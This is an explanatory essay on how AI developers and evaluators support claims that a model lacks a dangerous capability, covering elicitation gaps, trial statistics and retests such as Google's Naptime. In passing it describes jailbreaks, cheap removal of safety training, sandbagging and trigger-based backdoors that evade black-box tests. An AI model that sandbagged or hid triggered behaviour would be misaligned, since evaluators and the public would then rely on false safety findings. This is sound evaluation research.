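# Dating claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

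## What it means to say that a model lacks a dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help someone do serious harm, such as by building a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and some governments run their own. If the model does badly, the developer will usually report that it lacks the capability and release it with lighter protections than a more capable model would need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the scientific evidence on AI risks, says that companies and governments base some highly consequential release decisions partly on such results.

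An evaluation's result depends on the testers as well as the model. A model that fails a task when asked plainly may succeed with a better prompt, a web browser, fifty attempts or a little extra training. Trying to get a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation. Researchers keep developing new elicitation methods, and many of them work on old models. The elicitation gap is how much more a later method gets out of a model than the original evaluation did. A large enough gap can make a published finding wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

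### The four steps of an evaluation

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides an evaluation into four steps: name the harm and a way to measure it, construct a proxy task, elicit the model's best performance on that task, and extrapolate from the score to the harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked through a similar sequence for hacking. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting.)

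They describe a harm by who does it, how, and to what. In their main example, a technically minded person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They worry that the model would raise this person's skill to that of a cybersecurity apprentice or higher.

Evaluators can't run that test on a real power station, so they use a substitute. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. A computer can score these exercises by checking whether the solver found the string. To interpret the scores, evaluators ideally give the same exercises to people of different skill levels who have only internet search to help them. They can then attach a score to the threshold, the level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires extra protection.

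The testers then try to elicit the capability. How hard they should try depends on which attackers they are worried about, and a limited effort may be enough for unskilled ones. For skilled attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to give the model tools, build software around it that lets it work through many steps, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. The testers should stop only when more rounds bring little improvement and they know of no method that would predictably bring a large one.

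If the model fails the exercises, the evaluators extrapolate that it would be little help against a real target. This inference holds only if the exercises resemble the real work and the testers got close to the model's best performance. But commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly, and a hostile state may have a private collection of software vulnerabilities that would be better training data than anything the testers have. To allow for these problems, the authors suggest a conservative threshold, which leaves a safety margin between the measured result and the level that would cause alarm.

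A badly chosen proxy task is wrong from the start, but elicitation can be as good as anyone could manage at the time and still be outdated a year later.

### Inability claims and safeguard claims

"The model can't be used for this" may mean two things. An inability claim is that the model cannot do the task to the stated level "even absent any safeguards", as Goemans and colleagues put it. A safeguard claim is that the model may have the capability, but its protections stop people from using it. Those protections include training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts for abuse and vetting users. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They base the inability case on capability tests and the safeguard case on red-teaming, in which a team tries to get past the protections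 as an attacker would.

Claims that a model lacks a capability and claims that its safeguards work need tests of different versions of the model. A model that refuses every question about pathogens will score zero on a pathogen test whatever it knows, so evidence of inability has to come from a version that doesn't refuse. Evidence about safeguards has to come from the version users will meet. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies rarely reported both. Meta publicly reported its findings on Llama 3.1's chemical, biological and nuclear risks in one sentence, stating that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Readers could not tell which version Meta had tested.

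An inability claim fails if anyone gets the model to perform at the stated level by any means within the claim's scope. It also loses its support if a model that fails the proxy task turns out to help people in practice. A safeguard claim fails if someone finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse), removes the refusals through the developer's own fine-tuning service, or steals the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A jailbreak alone does not overturn an inability claim, because that claim does not depend on refusals.

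According to Bowen and colleagues, a model with weak refusals but no dangerous capability may still be safe to deploy, since a successful jailbreak gains the attacker little. They add that a model with strong refusals and a dangerous capability may be fit for a monitored online service, but its developer should not release the weights. An inability claim, if true, therefore gives more assurance than a safeguard claim, because it still holds if the model is jailbroken or its weights are stolen. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer can rely only on the safeguard claim.

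### Three readings of one negative result

Suppose the testers finish and the model has failed. Readers can take that result in at least three ways.

| Reading | Whose efforts it covers | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| "We did not get it to do this" | The testers', with the methods they used | An error in the record |
| "No stated adversary could with today's methods" | Those of a person or group described by skill, money, time and access to the model | Such an adversary succeeding with methods that existed at the time |
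| "No one ever will" | Everyone's, including with methods not yet invented | Anyone succeeding, at any date |

The evaluation directly supports only the claim that the evaluators did not get the model to do the task. To conclude anything about what an adversary could do, they have to compare their own abilities with the adversary's. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, write that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They think evaluators can likely manage this against amateurs but are doubtful about nation states, partly because what such states can do is classified.

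Redwood Research describes a more hopeful case, in which a red team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger than the group of all lone-wolf terrorists likely to try, and probably more skilled. The red team can also read about any better method that outside researchers publish, so a fresh test keeps the comparison fair. Shah and colleagues still call it naive to conclude that an outsider must fail because the developer's own staff did, since a real attacker may put in much more effort. They compensate by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the protections.

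None of this shows that no one will ever elicit the capability. To show that, the testers would have to represent "the entirety of the ML research community", which Redwood Research thinks a developer probably cannot arrange. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations never establish an upper limit on capability, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the model's best performance. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of one class of software flaws, then all of them when given new supporting software and repeated attempts. Statistics can bound how often a model would succeed under the method tested, but not under methods nobody has tried.

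A skilled team that fine-tunes a model for weeks and still fails to elicit a dangerous capability has learned a good deal about what an amateur could do with the model that month, but much less about what a well-funded laboratory could do in two years. Barnett and Thiergart therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that failed tests provide no strong evidence that a capability is missing.

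An invented example shows how a report can shift from one reading to another without anyone lying. In March, five testers at a developer spend two weeks on a new model. With good prompts and web search, it solves 3 of 40 laboratory troubleshooting problems, against a threshold of 20, and the technical appendix records this. The report's summary reads, "The model cannot give novices meaningful help in producing a pathogen." That sentence covers every novice and omits the two-week limit and the methods used. In September, a briefing for legislators lists the model among those "incapable of assisting biological attacks", without giving a date or specifying an adversary. In November, a graduate student publishes a cheap fine-tuning method, and with it the same model solves 24 of the 40 problems. The appendix is still true. The summary might have been fair about novices in March, but because it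 carried no date, it is now misleading. No test ever supported the briefing's claim.

A dated claim is meant to prevent this. It states the methods and date it rests on, how long it should hold, and what would end it sooner. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers never intended. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit, but wanted it to include a justified period of validity and the observed behaviour that would make it invalid. They wanted this because the developer was working to build many of the abilities that would undermine the argument, since those abilities also make a model more useful.

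### What happens when a claim fails

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and people reach it over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A mistaken claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability has quite different consequences for the two kinds.

The developer of a hosted model can repeat the evaluation as methods improve and act on a bad result by tightening filters, closing accounts or withdrawing the model. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to have an emergency procedure ready for taking a model offline. They also say this may not always work, because harm may come faster than monitoring can catch it and developers have strong incentives not to pull a product from the market. The developer could not withdraw a stolen copy, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights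 as of December 2025.

A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. Sites that host the files can delete them, which puts off casual users, but determined ones will find another copy. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that a developer can stay closed and open a model later, but cannot reverse an open release. It says that if a released model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, mitigation has to shift to the wider ecosystem. The problem also crosses borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest.

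Publishing the weights also weakens the original claim. Safeguards can be removed cheaply. Among the results collected in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. The case for safety must then rest mostly on the model's inability, but testers lose their advantage because attackers can now fine-tune the model too. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it, and to set the threshold lower than for a hosted one. They also point out that a professional team can strip a model's protections and post the result for ordinary users to download. What novices can do with an open-weight model therefore depends partly on how experts modify and share it.

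Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first. Z.AI then offered access through an online service and released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. The delay gives testers time to find mistakes while the developer can still act on them.

### The comparison with published data

Statistical agencies have faced a similar problem for decades. A census office publishes tables, or individual records without names, and assures the public that nobody can use them to learn facts about an identifiable person. In effect, the office is promising that the release is safe from attackers who may have information it doesn't know about and use methods that nobody has invented yet. It can't recall the release, because other people soon have copies. A developer that publishes an open-weight model is in much the same position.

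The comparison is useful because researchers have had longer to test such assurances about data. They have identified people in supposedly anonymous datasets by matching the datasets with other sources, and have worked out individual records from published totals. One response was differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a release can reveal about any one person, whatever an attacker knows.

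The comparison with a dataset is weak in one important way, because a model can be trained further. Later attackers may extract more from a dataset or combine it with other sources, but they cannot make it contain an answer that nobody gave. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities, which prompting or adjusting the model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. Bringing out a latent capability is a lot like attacking a dataset, since what the attacker wants was already in the release. Training in an absent capability has no real counterpart for datasets, because the attacker supplies part of what was missing. With enough data and computing power, someone could probably train many harmless models to do something dangerous. Unlike differential privacy, an inability claim therefore needs a limit on the adversary's resources.

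Privacy risk can also grow over time, because a person's census answers can stay sensitive for a lifetime while the outside information that might expose them accumulates. The danger from a model instead depends on its marginal uplift, meaning how much more someone can do with it than with everything else available to them. If someone disproves a claim about a three-year-old model after newer models have made the same help cheap and easy to get, the older model adds little risk.

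## What a failed attempt to elicit a capability proves

Suppose testers give a model a dangerous task 300 times and it fails every time. From those failures, they can estimate how often it might succeed if they kept testing with the same prompts and tools.

### The limit from zero successes

Call the model's true success rate p, and assume the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of the next. The chance of a single failure is 1 − p, and the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper limit, the testers find the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

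(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 300 independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 0.99%. The true rate could still be higher, but then the chance of 300 straight failures would be less than one in twenty.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. They warn researchers not to infer from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. When n is above about 30, the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require drug-safety staff to use this rule when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect.

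A limit of 1% sounds reassuring, but an attacker may make many more attempts than the testers did.

| True success rate | Chance of 0 successes in 300 attempts | Chance of at least 1 success in 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 39% |
| 0.001% | 99.7% | 5% |

If the true success rate were 0.1%, the testers would see no successes 74% of the time, but someone who made 5,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a server finds out quickly whether an attack worked and can automate the attempts. It matters less for laboratory plans, because an attacker with 5,000 plans, five of which would work, still has to identify which ones they are.

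When a task is long and expensive, testers may make only a few attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos ten attempts at "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system. The news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* says that Mythos succeeded three times and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not complete the exercise. If GPT-5.5 also had ten attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 26%, so GPT-5.5 may not have been much worse than Mythos.

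Testers can learn more from failures by measuring how close each one came to success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a given query will produce a harmful answer, even when the model usually refuses it. The method fits a line to a transformed version of the ten highest probabilities from a small test, then extrapolates to a larger number of queries. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. This improves on only recording zero successes, but it assumes that later queries resemble the ones in the test and that attackers don't adapt.

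### How far a clean result should change an opinion

Someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much weight to give a clean result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Under one, the model produces harmful outputs at an unacceptable rate p. Under the other, it does so at an acceptable fraction of that rate, rp. If n trials produce no harmful output, the ratio is

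Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

The updated odds that the model is unacceptable are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the model is acceptable. Kaur writes about harmful outputs, but the same arithmetic works for successes at a dangerous task.

In Kaur's main example, testers run 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, and see no harmful output. The unacceptable rate of harmful output is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is 1 in 2,000. A clean result is 0.77 times as likely at the unacceptable rate as at the acceptable one. Someone who began at even odds would therefore lower the probability of the unacceptable rate only to about 44%.

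The formula can also give the number of trials needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen target, τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)], or roughly −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

With r at one half, a tenfold shift in the odds (τ = 0.1) takes 458 clean trials if the unacceptable rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. Kaur bases the target τ on how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and starts at even odds, should want τ = 0.01. That takes 915 trials at a rate of 1% and 92,097 at a rate of 0.01%.

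A clean benchmark therefore can't provide the evidence wanted when the true rate is too low. If N is the largest number of trials anyone can run, the cutoff is about −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]. With 100,000 trials and a target of only halving the odds, it is 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular biological or chemical risk falls below this cutoff, since the true rates are mostly unmeasured. For any risk that does, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

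### Why the success rate of an attack is the wrong measure

A skilled red team can produce much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. To show this, Kaur replaces the two rates with q₁, the chance that a procedure succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. In capability tests, the unsafe model is one that has the capability and the acceptable model is one that lacks it. After one failure, the ratio is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

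Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of capable models and 10% of incapable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. The fixed benchmark in the earlier example would need about 4,400 prompts to match that one failure. If the campaign instead succeeds against 90% of capable models and 85% of incapable ones, a failure gives a ratio of only 0.67. Five independent failures bring it to 0.13, which is still weaker evidence than one failure of the more selective campaign. If both rates are 90%, a failure provides no evidence. The success rate against capable models is the same in all these cases, so readers can't interpret a failure if a report gives only that figure.

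A procedure can produce a positive result for an incapable model if the graders accept worthless answers, or if the testers fine-tune so heavily that they teach the model the skill. Careful testers can keep q₀, the probability of such a false positive, low. It is harder to establish q₁, the probability that the procedure brings out the capability when the model has it.

Kaur proposes that testers first try the procedure on a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their procedure worked on them. Even a procedure that works on the reference model may miss the same capability in the model under test, especially if that model recognises the test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

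Testers also have to avoid counting dependent attempts as separate trials. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each chosen in light of the last answer, has run one campaign rather than a hundred trials. Even fixed prompts may be near-copies. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ for groups of m similar prompts with correlation ρ. With 25 prompts to a group and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. If repeating a task always gives the same outcome, 30 tasks with ten attempts each count as only 30 trials, and the upper limit is 9.5% instead of 1%.

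### Tests designed to support a negative finding

Evaluators could do these calculations before making a claim. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the problem as a one-sided hypothesis test. Evaluators choose a threshold success rate p₀ and start by assuming that the model's true rate is at least p₀. They may report that the capability is absent, meaning that the true rate is below p₀, only if the model succeeds so rarely that this assumption becomes hard to maintain.

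To show that a model's success rate is below 1%, at the usual 5% error rate, testers need 299 trials without a success, or 473 trials if the model succeeds once. They also need statistical power, meaning a good chance of clearing a model that really is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would succeed at least once in 299 trials about 26% of the time, and so fail the zero-success test despite being below the threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the evaluations' policy claims.

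Testing for many capabilities at once requires more trials for each, because every additional test is another chance to clear a model by mistake. One of the corrections that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the tests. With ten capabilities and a 1% threshold for each, every capability would need 528 clean trials instead of 299. The paper also describes a sequential test, in which testers update a likelihood ratio after every attempt and stop once it passes a limit chosen in advance. If the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average.

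Red-teamers usually choose each case after seeing the result of the last and stop when they run out of ideas or money, which invalidates ordinary statistical tests. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, avoid this problem by treating the auditor as a gambler. The auditor starts with one unit of money and bets that the system will do badly on the next case. If the system has no weak spot, the odds offer no expected profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, whatever cases the auditor picks and whenever the betting stops. Reaching 20 units is therefore good evidence of a weak spot, and sometimes takes as few as 20 observations.

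An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing an audit with a large enough budget shows the whole system is robust only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weak spot that exists. They warn against claiming this when the auditor is weak. Their mathematics can correct for an auditor who keeps looking at the results, but not for methods of attack the auditor never tried.

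### Each limit covers one procedure

Kaur points out that the success rate p depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker considered and how testers choose their samples, as well as on the model. If p_A is the model's success rate with method A, the chance of 300 failures with that method is (1 − p_A)³⁰⁰. That expression doesn't contain p_B, the model's success rate with a method B that someone invents next year, so the failures put no limit on p_B. A million more failures with method A would push the upper limit on p_A close to zero but still allow p_B to be anything from 0 to 1.

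The computing budget is also part of the procedure. In the AI Security Institute's tests, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at that point. A capability limit calculated from those attempts wouldn't apply to an attacker who could use a billion.

Medical researchers face a milder form of this problem, because nobody is working on ways to make side effects more common. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for them, how many patients it followed, and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

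Kaur draws the same conclusion about the strongest inability claim, that no procedure could elicit the capability. The likelihood ratio for that claim stays close to 1 however many times the model fails a benchmark. A single success may refute the claim if other testers can reproduce it. If the procedure produces false successes 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 100 against the claim.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a related result for tests in which evaluators see only a model's inputs and outputs. If a model behaves safely except on trigger inputs, and one test input in a million is a trigger, random testing needs about three million queries for a 95% chance of hitting one. Choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help in the worst case, because the safe answers contain no clue to where the triggers are. These proofs concern models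 built to be as hard to test as possible, and any attacker except the one who planted the trigger would have to search for it just as the testers did.

Statistics on failed attempts with one elicitation method can't by themselves show that a different method would also fail. Testers also need either an assumption about how much better future methods will be or a reason why future methods don't matter to the claim.

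### The dispute over upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart think no such premise is available and conclude that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on capability. One reason they give is that there is no way to tell when elicitation is complete. Another is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from material in its prompt. A model that barely fails every part of a dangerous task might look safe in testing and learn what it lacks during use. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) raise a similar objection to AI governance frameworks in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that these frameworks ask for evidence that a model's catastrophic capability is bounded, but behavioural tests can reveal only the model's outputs.

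In an analysis for Redwood Research, Joshua Clymer defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound on what particular models will do in a particular setting. Clymer first holds the setting fixed, including the model and the methods available for using it. The developer then replaces the people who might misuse the model with a "bounding adversary", a red team at least as dangerous as they are. If the red team fails, the people it stands in for should fail too. When better methods appear, the developer runs the test again. Clymer also suggests forecasting how far the methods will improve.

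The two positions are closer than they look because they concern different limits. Barnett and Thiergart are discussing the most that anyone could ever get from the model, while Clymer is discussing the most that a stated adversary could get from it during a fixed period. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could support a claim of Clymer's kind if the evaluators were better than the attackers at eliciting capabilities, but they don't think current evaluations meet that condition.

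*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic elicit too little from their models and publish too little for outsiders to tell how large the shortfall is. A company may employ more skilled people than any terrorist group does but give them only two weeks and a small budget for the test. Without a positive control, readers can't tell whether the team's greater skill affected the result.

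Clymer's comparison of labour and skill also leaves out the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a red team that makes 300 attempts will usually see no successes, while equally skilled attackers who make 5,000 between them will usually succeed at least once. The developer of a hosted model could prevent this by limiting attempts or closing suspicious accounts. The case for safety would then depend partly on those safeguards, rather than only on the model's inability.

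Repeating the test works best when new methods are public, since the red team can't reproduce one that a government keeps secret. Even with public methods, if a developer tests every six months and someone publishes a much better method the day after a test, the old finding could stay in use for almost six months after it became wrong. The developer therefore also has to watch for new methods between scheduled tests.

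The AI Security Institute considers inability arguments good for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in them should decrease as test results approach the threshold. This middle position is sensible because a model that solves almost none of the test problems would need a very large improvement in elicitation to become dangerous, while one just under the threshold might need only a better prompt.

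Barnett and Thiergart's argument is stronger for AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes. To assess misuse, testers need to consider only what people can get a model to do. But a system pursuing its own aims might use abilities that no human has managed to elicit, so a human red team can't substitute for it. Clymer treats this as a separate and more complicated problem.

Clymer's argument also depends on the model staying on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result. Anyone can repeat the test on an open-weight model, but nobody can withdraw the copies. An attacker three years after release will have three years of research that the original red team didn't have. The method can therefore support a claim about what a stated adversary could do with an open-weight model on the day of release. A claim that covers a longer period requires forecasting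 how much elicitation will improve and how far its cost will fall. The same is true of a hosted model once someone steals its weights.

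## How better elicitation changes the result for the same model

The main ways to get a higher score from a model already tested are to word the prompt better, give the model tools and software to work with, allow it more attempts, let it spend more computing time on each task, or train it further. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call such techniques post-training enhancements because people apply them after the costly initial training. The table uses their cost estimates for step-by-step prompts and for fine-tuning.

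| Method | What changes | Cost | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompt | The text the model receives, such as worked examples or a request to reason step by step | No training; up to about ten times the computing per answer for step-by-step reasoning | Any user |
| Tools and agent software | The model can run code, look things up, see the results and correct itself | Mostly programmers' time | A programmer with access to the model, then anyone once the software is public |
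| More attempts | The model tries repeatedly and someone keeps the best result | Rises in proportion to the attempts | Any user who can recognise a success |
| More computing time per task | Each attempt can run longer before it stops | Rises with the tokens used | Any paying user, up to the developer's limits |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Usually under 1% of the computing for the original training, plus the cost of examples | Anyone, for an open-weight model; for a hosted model, only customers to whom the developer offers it |

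People can combine these methods, as Google's researchers did in the best-known case of a retest overturning a reported weakness.

### Meta's exploitation tests and Project Naptime

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) presented Meta's security tests for language models. In some of them, a model had to exploit a flaw in a short, computer-generated program. In the buffer-overflow tests, the program copies its input into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the length, so a long enough input spills over and changes a number stored nearby. A model got half a point for changing the number and a full point for changing it to a value in a given range. Most models scored zero, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05.

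Meta's team concluded that the models had "a ways to go before performing well on this benchmark" and that, in their present state, they were unlikely to disrupt either attack or defence in software exploitation.

That was in April 2024. In June, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, published much higher scores for the same model. They thought Meta had made the tests unrealistically hard. Meta's prompt gave the model a whole source file and required it to reply with a single string in a fixed format. The model couldn't write out its reasoning, run the program or learn from a near miss.

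Google's system, Project Naptime, let the model work more like a human security researcher. The model could reason at length, browse the code, run exact calculations in Python and use a debugger to see what its input did to the program's memory. The system automatically checked whether each solution the model submitted worked. The model had up to 20 separate attempts at each problem, with up to 16 steps per attempt.

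| GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer-overflow tests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, rerun by Google | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the gain came from the tools and the space to reason. Repeated attempts with Meta's original prompt raised the score only to 0.20, entirely through solutions that earned half a point, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at about 0.5.

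Only part of GPT-4 Turbo's gain on a second set of tests, covering other kinds of memory error, came from Naptime. Its score rose from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76 with 20 Naptime attempts, but Google had also installed a better crash detector, which by itself doubled the single-attempt score to 0.32. Some of the programs also contained an easy crash that Meta hadn't intended. With that crash removed, the model scored 0.55 with Naptime and 0.32 with the plain prompt, both over 20 attempts.

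Weaker models didn't always benefit. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 on the buffer-overflow tests after 20 Naptime attempts, against 0.19 with Meta's prompt, apparently because it couldn't reliably use several tools in sequence. Google's own Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 0.26 to 0.72 after the researchers added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

Meta's scores were accurate for the method it used, and Google got similar ones by repeating that method. But Meta's statement that models were far from doing well on the benchmark was wrong about GPT-4 Turbo on the day Meta published it, since debuggers, Python and step-by-step reasoning were all available. Naptime did not refute Meta's broader statement about disrupting security. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought such tools needed substantial progress before they would matter much to working researchers, because a large part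 of the job is finding where to look in a big system, while the test programs always contained a flaw.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* similarly concludes that the model had no dangerous hacking ability but that Meta's reasoning was "totally wrong". That seems fair, because a method that gives a score of 5% to a model capable of 100% would probably also have given a dangerous model a low score. The low score was therefore very weak evidence of safety.

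### Prompts and agent software

Sometimes testers can raise a score greatly just by fixing a mistake. *SecEval*, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, limits each answer to five tokens. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) ran it on GPT-5.4 through a service that rejected limits below 16 tokens. All 2,189 requests returned an error message. The scoring program searched these messages for the letters A to D and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a 16-token limit, the accuracy was 81.4%.

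Errors like this are easy to find by reading the raw output. It is harder to tell whether a working scaffold is good enough. A scaffold is the agent software that passes a model its task, carries out its commands, returns the results and determines when to stop.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the first scaffold, the model alternated between thinking and acting in a simple loop. In the second, the same model acted as planner, actor and reviewer. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan before using any tools. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5.

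The 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those attempts count as failures. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the results went against Starace's prediction that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffolds. Starace also cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of real software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavier elicitation.

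Other comparisons found almost no gain. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its general-purpose scaffolds look primitive beside Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, so sceptics suspected that METR was underestimating those models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports a direct test. When the researcher repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, about what a coin toss would give. GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%.

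*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also found that changing the scaffold made only a modest difference to the same model's success rate, between 0 and 8 percentage points. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A better scaffold can therefore make a capability affordable to a poorer attacker without changing the model's score.

These results are consistent if the gain depends mainly on how good the first scaffold was. Meta started with no scaffold and a prompt that prevented reasoning, so Google had a lot of room for improvement. METR started with scaffolds it had developed over years. Good elicitation takes skilled labour. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and did less for the others.

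Organisations testing the same model can also differ in effort. According to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Anthropic scored a version of Claude Sonnet at 0.21 on some AI research tasks, whereas METR had got 0.51. Anthropic cautioned that the scores weren't directly comparable. But the next version of Sonnet scored only 0.24 in Anthropic's tests, so who ran the tests seems to have mattered more than which version they tested.

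### More attempts

Google DeepMind originally gave its model one attempt at each task in its only test of AI research ability, and reported a score of about 0.15. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* recounts that DeepMind later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A reader who saw only the original score might reasonably have concluded that the model was far below a worrying level.

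A model scores higher when it gets several tries at each task, and the higher score is the fairer one if the model's users can recognise a success. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, partly because it expected that someone could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models gain from repeated attempts at a question. The team, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models up to 999 chances to submit an answer within each run. The average gain over the first submission ranged from 6.4 percentage points on research-level mathematics to 17.3 on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert questions from many fields. In half the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct,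 which raised the gain on the expert questions from 9.3 points to 25.2.

In these figures, the model succeeds if any of its answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. They fell most on medical questions, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. An attacker who can't check the answers would face the same problem, so a best-of-many score would overstate how much the model helps.

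### More computing time for each task

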